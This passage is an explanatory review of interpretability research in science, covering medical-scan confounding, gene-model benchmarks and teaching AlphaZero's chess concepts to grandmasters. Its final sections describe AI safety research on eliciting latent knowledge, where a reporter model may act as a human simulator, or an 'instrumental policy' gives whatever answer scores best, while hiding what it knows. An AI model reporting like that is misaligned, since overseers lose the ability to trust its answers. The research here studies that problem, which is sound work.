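Cirrhosis can cause ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and it also raises the risk of liver cancer. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have cirrhosis, and that 600 of these and 100 of the other 9,000 have ascites. Suppose also that 10% of patients with cirrhosis and 1% of those without it develop cancer, whether or not they have ascites. Then 61 of the 700 patients with ascites develop cancer (8.7%), compared with 129 of the 9,300 without it (1.4%). Ascites strongly predicts cancer here but has no effect on the risk. The same pattern will appear in any hospital that treats cirrhosis, so replication can't reveal the mistake of taking ascites for a cause.

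Comparing patients who all have cirrhosis, or who all lack it, does reveal it. Holland and colleagues used a method called double machine learning to make such comparisons for many variables at once. It assumes that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θT + r(W)

where p is the probability of the disease, T the feature's activation, W the list of possible confounders and r(W) the risk that comes from them. Machine learning models first estimate r(W) and the part of T that W can predict. The method then asks whether the rest of T still predicts the disease. If it doesn't, θ is close to zero and the adjusted odds ratio, e^θ, is close to 1.

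For W, the researchers used age, sex, race, weight for height, alcohol use and smoking, together with up to ten other features that strongly predicted the same disease. Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) remained at the Stanford hospital where they were found, and 643 of 3,109 (20.7%) at Mayo. In a pattern that makes medical sense, the main ascites feature kept 14 of its 68 associations, including only one of its ten with liver disease, while the cirrhosis feature kept six of its nine with liver disease.

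But the method can only adjust for the variables in W. Adjusting for a consequence of the feature can hide a real effect, so the researchers left out any candidate whose correlation with the tested feature was 0.35 or more, a cutoff they chose by inspecting examples. This sometimes excluded a real confounder. For example, the automatic adjustment left out liver disease because it correlated too closely with a feature for an enlarged spleen, and the spleen feature still predicted liver cancer. When the researchers added cirrhosis and other liver findings by hand, the association weakened.

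The records also cause problems. Two features for abnormal heart rhythm may predict heart disease only because doctors order the test when they already suspect heart disease. A disease first recorded two years after a scan may already have been present but undiagnosed when the scan was taken.

Causes can also be missing from the results. High LDL cholesterol is a well-established cause of heart disease, yet the cholesterol features did not stand out as predictors of it. Holland and colleagues suggest that many of the patients were taking statins. Treating the people at highest risk can hide the link between cholesterol and heart disease.

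Most of the strong associations are familiar to doctors, which is some evidence that the procedure works. The best candidate for something new is a scan feature called I87. It predicted 96 of the 141 diseases, of which 73 replicated at Mayo, and 52 survived adjustment at Stanford. It is related to the liver and bile ducts and is more common after gallbladder removal, but neither gallbladder removal nor the other conditions the researchers tried fully explained it. They say it could be a sign that radiologists have never recognised. Because it predicts about two-thirds of the diseases tested, it could also be a general sign of poor health. Nobody has yet said what a radiologist should look for.

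Adding ten Glyph features to published risk markers raised the average AUROC across 21 diseases from 0.749 to 0.774. For Alzheimer's, it made no detectable difference (0.840 and 0.842).

### Two findings that reached the laboratory

Experiments deal with confounding by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. In 2021 Žiga Avsec and colleagues used this approach to test a rule about transcription factors, proteins that attach to short DNA patterns called motifs and turn genes up or down. They trained a network, BPNet, to take 1,000 letters of DNA and predict exactly where four of these proteins bind in mouse stem cells. They then used attribution to score each letter and grouped the high-scoring stretches to find the motifs.

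The researchers placed pairs of motifs at different distances in artificial sequences and recorded BPNet's predictions to learn how the motifs work together. In the predictions, the protein Nanog binds best when its motifs are separated by about 10.5 DNA letters, the length of one turn of the helix, or by a multiple of that distance. Some pairs also cooperate in only one direction. A motif for the protein Sox2 increases nearby Nanog binding, but a Nanog motif has little effect on Sox2 binding.

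The researchers then used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to change letters within motifs in living cells and measured binding again. The results supported the one-way effect. Edited and unedited cells differ in little besides those letters, so a hidden confounder is unlikely to explain the results. However, the edits covered very few of the places where these proteins bind, so they don't show how generally the rule holds.

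The second case is an antibiotic. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Felix Wong and colleagues measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and whether they harmed human cells. They trained networks on the results, then used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds. In each promising compound, they used a search algorithm to look for a rationale, meaning a small part of the molecule that the networks would score highly by itself.

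Compounds that share a rationale form a possible structural class. The researchers bought and tested 283 compounds, and the active ones were disproportionately common in the classes proposed from the rationales. One class worked against bacteria that resist standard antibiotics, including MRSA, and reduced infections in mice.

As with a theorem, this success doesn't depend on how the network worked, since the compounds kill bacteria in a dish whether or not the rationale correctly describes the network's calculation. The rationale also doesn't explain how the compounds kill. Further experiments pointed to damage to the electrochemical gradient across the bacterial membrane, which nobody could have inferred from the highlighted atoms. The rationales did help the researchers choose a family of molecules instead of a list of unrelated ones. Tests in mice are only an early step towards a medicine.

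### Attention that follows co-expression

A cell's expression profile records how much RNA it contains from each gene, a rough measure of how active the gene is. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on the profiles of about 30 million cells each. Biologists hoped that these transformers had learned which genes control which others, and that they might be able to read a map of gene regulation from the models' attention weights.

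Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, used experiments in which CRISPR had turned down one gene at a time. If gene A controls gene B, turning down A should change B. The paper tested whether the attention between A and B predicts which genes change.

| Score for each gene B | AUROC in leukaemia cells (K562) | AUROC in retinal cells (RPE1) |
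|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention between A and B | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between A and B | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| How much B varies in untreated cells | 0.88 | 0.87 |

An AUROC of 0.70 is less impressive beside the last row, which ignores A entirely. Genes that already vary a lot tend to change after almost any disturbance. When Kendiukhov combined three such properties of B, the AUROC in the leukaemia cells was 0.895, and adding attention lowered it by 0.0004.

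Experiments that removed parts of a model led to the same conclusion. Geneformer is a transformer with 324 attention heads, each with its own weights, and some matched a database of known regulatory links better than others. Removing the 50 that matched best had no significant effect on the model's predictions, while removing 20 random heads made them slightly worse.

Attention clearly beat correlation in the retinal cells, so it sometimes captures more than which genes are active together. In experiments that turned genes up instead of down, it did worse than correlation (0.55 versus 0.65).

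SAEs led to a similar conclusion. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) matched between 29% and 59% of the features in these two models to known biology, such as groups of genes that work together. Its measure of whether features responded specifically to perturbations came out at only 6.2%. These findings are compatible because two genes may rise and fall together when a third controls both. A feature for the pair would match a known pathway, but turning down one of the pair would leave the other unchanged.

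Posner and colleagues cite single-cell models as evidence that nobody can extract mechanisms from a trained model unless its training encouraged them. BPNet is a partial counterexample, because its developers trained it only to predict. A likely reason for the difference is that BPNet's input was the DNA that the proteins bind to, in many thousands of natural arrangements, whereas an expression profile shows the joint result of all the cell's controls at once.

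### Predicting the effect of switching a gene off

A model might encode information about gene regulation in a form that neither attention nor SAEs reveal. If so, it should at least predict what happens when someone alters a gene. Published scores for this task were often very high but misleading. Suppose five genes have activities of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and a perturbation raises the first from 1 to 2. A model that predicts no change gets a correlation of 0.99 with the true result, because the other four genes stay the same.

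Gao (2026), in *The Delta Gap*, measured this effect for GEARS, a widely used network. Across 509 perturbations absent from its training data, the network's predicted activities had a correlation of 0.977 with the measured ones, but its predicted changes had a correlation of 0.076 with the measured changes. Predicting the average change from the training data every time gave 0.267. The paper is a single-author preprint that names the wrong cell line for a second dataset, so the exact figures need confirmation, but an earlier and more thorough study supports the same conclusion.

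Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, and asked the developers to check the code. The first task was to predict the effect of activating two genes together after seeing the effect of each alone. The baseline added the two changes, so if one gene raises a third gene's activity by 2 units and the other raises it by 1, it predicts 3. Every model had a substantially larger error than the baseline.

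Adding individual effects can't predict interactions, in which the joint effect differs from the sum, so the networks could have improved on addition here. But none of them found interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change. For most genes, the predictions of three of the models did not vary with the perturbation.

The second task was to predict the effect of altering a gene that had not been altered in the training data. None of the networks consistently beat the average of the training data. Linear models using gene representations learned by scGPT or scFoundation did beat it, but they did not consistently beat a linear model fitted to the training data alone. Only a linear model first trained on a separate set of perturbation results consistently beat all the others. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues note that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, which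 Geneformer's developers had excluded from its training. *Systema* later reported similar results for GEARS, scGPT and a third method on ten datasets.

### Did the models of 2026 do better?

Some did, though mostly not by learning gene regulation from cells. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) compared more than 600 models. On one of the datasets that Ahlmann-Eltze's team had used, they also found no clear benefit from foundation models. They then used a larger collection with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines. To predict the effect of an unseen perturbation, they found the genes whose representations were most similar to the perturbed gene's and averaged the known effects of altering those genes.

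In leukaemia cells, the best representation closed 77% of the gap between predicting the average and the limit set by experimental error. But the ten best representations all came from prior knowledge, such as networks of known protein interactions and written descriptions of genes. scGPT and the larger versions of AIDO.Cell, both trained on expression profiles, also beat a simple statistical baseline, but by a smaller margin. The researchers work at GenBio AI, which makes AIDO.Cell, though their own products did not come top. The study is good evidence that the effects of perturbations can be predicted, but weak evidence that a model has discovered something biologists didn't know, because the best predictions relied on existing knowledge.

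An open competition had similar results. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions for stem cells, and Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concluded that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on every measure, although they had improved at identifying which genes change. The winning team also gave its network each gene's average activity and how often the gene had changed in the training data, which are the same kind of simple properties that beat Geneformer's attention.

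The answer also depends on the measure. According to *VCBench* (2026), simple baselines can match complex models in some settings, while measures focused on each perturbation's specific effect can favour deep learning. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as undecided. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported that a simple method matched or beat deep models on the related task of predicting how new groups of cells respond to a known stimulus. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) sets a harder test, with six cell lines and no training data made for the competition.

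### Which confirmations count for most?

The table ranks four kinds of confirmation, from weakest to strongest, by the alternative explanations that each leaves open.

| Confirmation | What it makes less likely | What could still be wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple model built on the finding also predicts well | The signal exists only in the network's own representation | Chance, or any bias in the data | Eleven fragment measures, on the 81 training patients |
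| It works in a new cohort | Chance, and peculiarities of the first dataset | A confounder that both cohorts share | Fragment length in 25 new people; 54.7% of Glyph's associations at Mayo |
| It survives adjustment for confounders | The confounders that someone measured and included | Confounders that nobody measured or that the method left out | 1,198 of Glyph's 4,463 associations |
| An experiment changes the supposed cause and gets the predicted result | Confounding in general | The effect may not extend beyond the cells or animals tested | BPNet's one-way cooperation between motifs |

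An experiment also confirmed that the molecules in the antibiotic class work, but it did not show which part of each molecule is responsible.

The ranking reflects the kind of evidence, not the amount. A new cohort of 10,000 people can be stronger evidence than an adjustment with badly chosen variables, and 25 people are hardly enough for a replication. Every row also needs a baseline, because the attention weights would have looked like a success if nobody had compared them with the variance of a single gene.

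Researchers can't give people Alzheimer's disease to test whether it changes their DNA fragments, but they can run experiments to test the most worrying alternative explanations. They could divide each blood sample into portions, process the portions after different delays and check whether the 11 measures change. If the measures changed, the team would have to compare patients and healthy people again, using samples processed after equal delays. This experiment would cost far less than studying a large new cohort, and it would show whether such a cohort needs stricter rules for handling blood.

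## Can people learn a concept that only the model had?

Nobody knows what Glyph's scan feature I87 stands for, and there may be no word for it. A radiologist might still learn to recognise it by studying scans that activate it strongly, just as people recognise faces they can't describe. Researchers have tried to teach unnamed concepts this way in chess, where programs play far better than any person and testing whether a player has learned something is fairly easy.

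### Two overlapping sets

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures the problem as two overlapping sets. H contains the concepts that people have, and M contains those that a machine has. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that even a concept in the overlap probably differs between the two. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would prefer a new label, such as sentiment_M, as a reminder that it may not match what people mean by sentiment.

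People could learn most from the part of M outside H. A famous hint that this part exists is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would make the same move.

Probes can't find concepts that only the model has, because they search for concepts that people have already labelled. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. They found many strong matches, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Sparse autoencoders can find unlabelled concepts, but researchers often keep only the features that match a known label.

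### Finding a chess concept without a label

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that humans did not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the number of puzzles used to calculate each percentage.

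AlphaZero combines a network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with one that it had considered and rated lower. They assumed that a concept is a direction v in the network's activations, and that the preferred line contains more of it at every step. They then looked for the v that minimises

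|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

where zₜ⁺ is the activation at step t of the preferred line and zₜ⁻ the activation at the same step of the other line. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero. If the purpose of a plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the lines last for two steps:

| | Preferred line | Other line | Difference |
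|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (3, 4) | (2, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Step 2 | (5, 1) | (4, 3) | (1, −2) |

The conditions as written also allow v to be all zeros, so a solver has to require some minimum gap. With a gap of 1, the best solution is v = (1, 0). The second neuron gets zero weight because it is higher in the preferred line at step 1 but lower at step 2. The researchers also added rejected lines that branch off later, which narrows v further. Because the problem is convex, a solver can't get stuck in a local optimum, which can happen when training a sparse autoencoder.

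To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other.

### Two filters

Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first was teachability. For each direction, they collected positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line satisfied the conditions above. They chose as a student the latest version of AlphaZero whose best move matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the others.

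A student could improve simply because its teacher is stronger. To control for this, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved much less. The researchers report that this stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter was novelty. The researchers found the main directions in which AlphaZero's activations vary on positions from its own games, and did the same for positions from grandmasters' games. The novelty score is

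|v − v_H|² − |v − v_A|²

where v_H is the best approximation to v that uses k directions from the human games, and v_A is the best one that uses k directions from AlphaZero's games. For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and k = 1. If the main human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1), the errors are 0.64 and 0.36, so the score is 0.28. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

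The novelty score compares AlphaZero's games with human games, so it does not measure what grandmasters know. A player may know an idea but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. The two collections also overlap heavily. In one layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and human games covered 7,857, about 5% fewer.

### Four grandmasters

The researchers recruited four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

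| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 |

The journal version gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 7 out of 15, but its reported gain of 6% fits 7 out of 16, as does the preprint's final score of 44%. Either way, the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before, and the first grandmaster accounts for almost half of the total gain.

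Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain highly significant, but eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles can't produce a standard error below about 0.32. As a rougher check, if each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5.5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published standard error implies.

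An answer counted as correct only if it agreed with AlphaZero. According to the 2023 preprint, a grandmaster who found the right move for the wrong reason got no credit. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so agreeing with it is a reasonable standard in chess, though agreement doesn't prove that a move is best.

The more serious problem is that the study had no control group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might start looking for strange, slow moves in every position. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think it less likely for players who routinely look for unexpected ideas. The puzzles in the final phase may also have been easier, because random allocation doesn't balance such small sets well. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

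### What did the grandmasters learn?

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for one concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards. In one puzzle, this grandmaster had moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's new position weakens the defence of Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved.

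In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn from in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues suggest both plans improve the placement of White's pieces and exploit weaknesses for long-term advantage. They admit it isn't immediately clear exactly what the positions have in common, and that their descriptions may not fully capture the concept.

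They also point out that any description will make a concept sound familiar, because it has to use existing words. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. The grandmasters were surprised to see such ideas combined in positions where they go against normal principles. On this reading, the grandmasters already knew the individual ideas and learned something about when to use them.

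### Go players and their programs

Go offers evidence from many more players. Superhuman programs became publicly available in 2017, and professionals now study with them routinely. *Computers and chess masters* summarises research that found the quality of players' moves changed little before 2017, then improved by two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

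Such studies judge a move by how much it lowers the player's chance of winning, as estimated by a Go program. Players who simply memorised a program's usual openings would therefore score better. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program, which could come from copying or understanding. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) also cites evidence of much more innovation in openings between 2018 and 2021, though a move that is new to human Go may still have come from a program.

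South Korean players doing military service were closer to a control group, because they had no access to the programs. They didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This supports the view that the programs caused the improvement, although the soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

These players saw the programs' moves and evaluations and could ask about as many positions as they liked, so they didn't need anyone to look inside a network. Even if the Go players did learn new concepts, that doesn't show that extracting concepts from activations helps. Testing this would require comparing people taught with positions chosen using a concept vector to people taught with other positions from the program's games. Schut and colleagues made this comparison only with their student networks.

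### A controlled experiment with 1,155 people

No one seems to have repeated the grandmaster study with a control group. The closest recent test is a simpler experiment in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026). Participants made ten moves through a network of links, gaining or losing points with each move. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid losses, so they rarely discover it. A program found it in under five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks, while people had time for only six networks.

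The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the first eight players were copies of the program. Players in later generations saw the scores of some players from the previous generation, picked one to learn from and watched that player's moves. They knew some of these players might be machines, but not which ones. Every network was new, so nobody could succeed by memorising a route.

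| | Human-only populations | Populations that began with machines |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 600 | 555 |
| Populations in which people used the best strategy | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Populations that kept it until the last generation | Not applicable: one person found it late, and four others learned it | 9 of 15 |
| People who described it in writing | Almost none, except in that one population | About 30% to 50% in each later generation |

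People in the human-only populations also practised and copied successful players, so neither practice nor copying can explain the difference. The experiment therefore has the control that the chess study lacked. It shows that people can learn a general strategy from a machine's examples and pass it on after the machine is removed.

However, Brinkmann and colleagues designed the task so that its strategy would be hard to find and easy to learn, and the experiment can't show how common such strategies are among those that machines discover. The strategy is also easy to put into words, and anyone who has saved money already understands accepting a loss now for a larger gain later. As in chess, people mainly had to learn that a familiar idea applied where they hadn't expected it to.

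### What successful teaching verifies

If people do better on new examples after studying others, and a control group doesn't, the examples share something that people can learn and use. This rules out a pattern that works in only one position, but it doesn't show what people learned. Suppose the best move in every puzzle for a concept is a quiet move rather than an obvious attack. A grandmaster who learns only "don't attack yet" will do just as well on them as one who has learned AlphaZero's concept. Testing both on similar-looking puzzles in which the attack is correct would distinguish them.

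Teaching two groups of grandmasters different concepts and testing everyone on both would help to rule out priming. If the grandmasters had merely learned to look for strange moves, both groups should improve about equally on both concepts. If they had learned the concepts themselves, each group should improve more on the concept it was taught. This check seems necessary because the student networks trained on positions for one concept also got better at random positions.

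The students and the grandmasters received only positions that the vector v had helped to select, not v itself, so their success doesn't show that AlphaZero uses v to choose its moves. To test that, researchers could steer AlphaZero's activations along v and check whether its moves still follow the plan.

Outside games, agreement with the model is also a poor measure of whether a concept is true of the world. Radiologists trained on X-rays labelled with the COVID-19 classifiers' answers might learn to look at the letters at the edge of the image, and so agree with the classifiers much more often without getting any better at recognising the disease. A chess plan can be tested by playing it out, but a medical concept would have to be tested against diagnoses made independently of the model. The teachability filter may also remove true concepts along with useless ones, since it discards whatever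 the student can't learn.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose giving machine concepts new words, or neologisms. They accept that existing words could probably describe any concept at sufficient length, but architecture would be hard to discuss if everyone had to describe a house instead of saying "house". A short word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat". To be useful, a word has to be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to be informative.

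Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent it. Each training example has a prompt that contains the new word, a response that fits the intended meaning, and one that doesn't. The model's other parameters stay fixed, so its behaviour changes only when someone uses the word.

Two of the first tests taught human concepts to Google's Gemma model. In one, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, with and without a new word for varied answers. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69). Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it found the number within 100 tries only about 20% of the time. The new word made its guesses much more varied, which helped it find the number.

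Only the third test tried to teach people a concept from the model. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a new word, good_M, on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for "extremely good_M" responses, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". Reading the responses taught the researchers that Gemma scored effusive recipes highly and often gave refusals the lowest scores. The difference in scores is small, and a comparison with the ordinary word "good" would show whether the new word adds anything.

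Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples each new word closed:

share closed = (result with the word − normal result) / (result in the training examples − normal result)

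The average was 92%, although the word for long answers closed only 36%.

They then asked Gemma what each word meant. Gemma could have made up its answers, so they tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. Longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the best single-word synonyms closed 39%. A description that passes this test has the right effect on the model but may still mislead people.

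Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that had been trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, also gave shorter answers, with the median falling from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people wouldn't take it to mean "short".

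This is a small example of something that was in M but not in H, and a person can learn it from one sentence. The seven concepts were all human ones that the researchers chose in advance, so these tests provide little evidence about whether a new word could capture something like AlphaZero's plans. The tests also measured how the models responded to the words, not whether people could learn their meanings.

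## What if no person can check what the model knows?

People can test a chess plan or a conjecture without relying on the model that suggested it. But a model may learn things that no experiment, proof or expert can confirm, and then people could rely only on interpreting the model. AI safety researchers have studied this case closely because they expect future systems to know much more than the people who supervise them. "Know" here only means that the model's activations contain the information and that its outputs depend on it.

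### Learning from a model that never acts

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes one plan for using such knowledge, called microscope AI. At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of networks. Under the plan, developers train a network to predict but never let it choose actions. They study its internals to find out what it has learned, and people use those findings to decide what to do. Olah contrasts Google Translate, which gives people translations, with an imagined interface that would give them all the knowledge of language it contains.

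Using a network only to predict is appealing mainly because it is safer. An agent, a system that acts to pursue goals, can do great harm if its goals are wrong, but a network that only predicts takes no actions, and people use its knowledge only after they have understood it. The knot project was a small example, in which the network only made predictions and mathematicians did the rest.

One objection is the amount of work involved. Olah thinks people could translate a network into code that they can read, but accepts that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. ARC, which has a stricter standard of understanding, has so far only partly explained a network with 432 parameters.

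Olah agrees that microscopes would probably lose out to agents, because a company that lets its system act doesn't have to wait for anyone to read it. He ranks microscopes last among four uses of interpretability. They might still be practical if the most advanced developers had a long lead over everyone else.

It's also unclear whether people could trust what they learn by interpreting a network. Olah expects networks' concepts to become clearer as networks approach human ability, then more alien as they surpass it. If so, the concepts people would most like to learn from a network would also be the hardest to check.

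### Inaccessible information

In 2020 Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, gave a name to knowledge that a model has but that training can't easily make it report. He called information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things that people can check would also report it correctly. Anything else is inaccessible. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* lists Christiano's examples, including these:

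| Accessible | Inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? |
| How will senators vote? | What alliances exist in the senate? |
| Will the machine break tomorrow? | Does this part have damage that is hard to see? |
| Is this argument convincing? | Is this argument correct? |

A model may need the information on the right to predict what is on the left, but its developers can only reward it for those predictions.

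Flint imagines a world where scientists have machine learning but haven't discovered Newton's laws. They train a network to predict the planets' positions and to describe the laws behind them. They can't compare the description with the true laws, so they reward descriptions that are short and plausible. But a plausible description can be false. For over a thousand years, astronomers found Ptolemy's theory that planets move on combinations of circles plausible.

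Flint assumes that such a network has discovered Newton's laws, since they are the most compact way to predict the planets. A commenter replied that this was unrealistic because older models had also made good predictions. The later experiments on orbits support the commenter, because the network that made the best predictions represented ellipses instead of forces. A scientist in Flint's scenario would therefore have to find out both what the network had learned and whether its description was honest.

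Christiano mainly worried that a model would learn what he called the instrumental policy, which is to give whatever answer will score best in training. This policy might be easier to learn than honesty. A model that predicts people well only has to predict which answer they will like, while an honest model has to translate its internal representations into words.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned this worry into a research problem. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor predicts what the vault's camera will show for a given plan. The owners choose plans whose predicted video looks good. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video accurately, the predictor may have to represent the theft, even though nobody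 can see it in the video.

The developers therefore add a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. The direct translator gives the answer contained in the predictor's activations. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

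| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture in front of the camera | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The developers could install a second camera and add the third case to the training data with the right label. But a reporter could then learn to predict what a person with two cameras would believe, and a better thief could fool both cameras.

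Christiano and colleagues proposed a series of training strategies and found a situation in which each could fail. For example, developers could favour simpler reporters, but this would fail if the predictor's description of the world differed so much from people's that translating it was more complicated than simulating a person.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one that the system itself considers most probable. During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. A system that always gives this guess is an evaluation simulator, which is the human simulator in a more general form. They prove two results about it:

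- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

Their example of the second result is a system that judges whether code is correct. Suppose an engineer labels every training example correctly. The system could learn either to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict. The two would give different answers only when code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

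The second result assumes that training doesn't favor any system over others that do equally well. Real training procedures have inductive biases that favor some systems, so one of these procedures might reliably produce honest reporters. But nobody could confirm this from the answers to questions that people can already check. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, which makes their version of the problem easier than the real one.

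### Letting people judge a readable hypothesis

Another approach avoids asking the network what it knows. Christiano proposed it in 2020, and Beth Barnes explained it the following year under the name imitative generalisation. Instead of searching for parameters that fit the data, developers search for a hypothesis z that people can read. People judge how plausible z is and how well it predicts the examples, and the search minimises

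log₂(1/P(z)) + Σ log₂(1/P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z))

where P(z) is the probability that people give to the hypothesis, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability they would give to the right label yᵢ for the example xᵢ if z were true. As in ARC's surprise accounting, the unit is the bit. People then use the winning hypothesis to make predictions about new cases. Because this would take them far too long, the developers train models to imitate their judgements.

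Suppose people use 500 X-rays from the flawed COVID-19 collection to compare three hypotheses. The first predicts each label with a probability of 80%, and the other two with 99%. The plausibility penalties are invented.

| Hypothesis | Cost of implausibility | Cost of the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy lungs indicate COVID-19 | 3 bits | 161 bits | 164 bits |
| The style of the letters indicates COVID-19 everywhere | 40 bits | 7 bits | 47 bits |
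| The letters show where an image came from, which matches the diagnosis only in this collection; elsewhere, look at the lungs | 10 bits | 7 bits | 17 bits |

The third hypothesis does best. A person who uses it will ignore the letters at a new hospital, although no image in the collection shows that this is right. People know this from their understanding of hospitals, which ordinary training doesn't use.

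The method is limited by the best hypothesis that people can read. If a network's knowledge consists of millions of small regularities, a readable hypothesis may predict much worse than the network, so developers would have a reason to keep using the network. A long search might also find a hypothesis that people wrongly consider plausible.

### Searching for a truth direction

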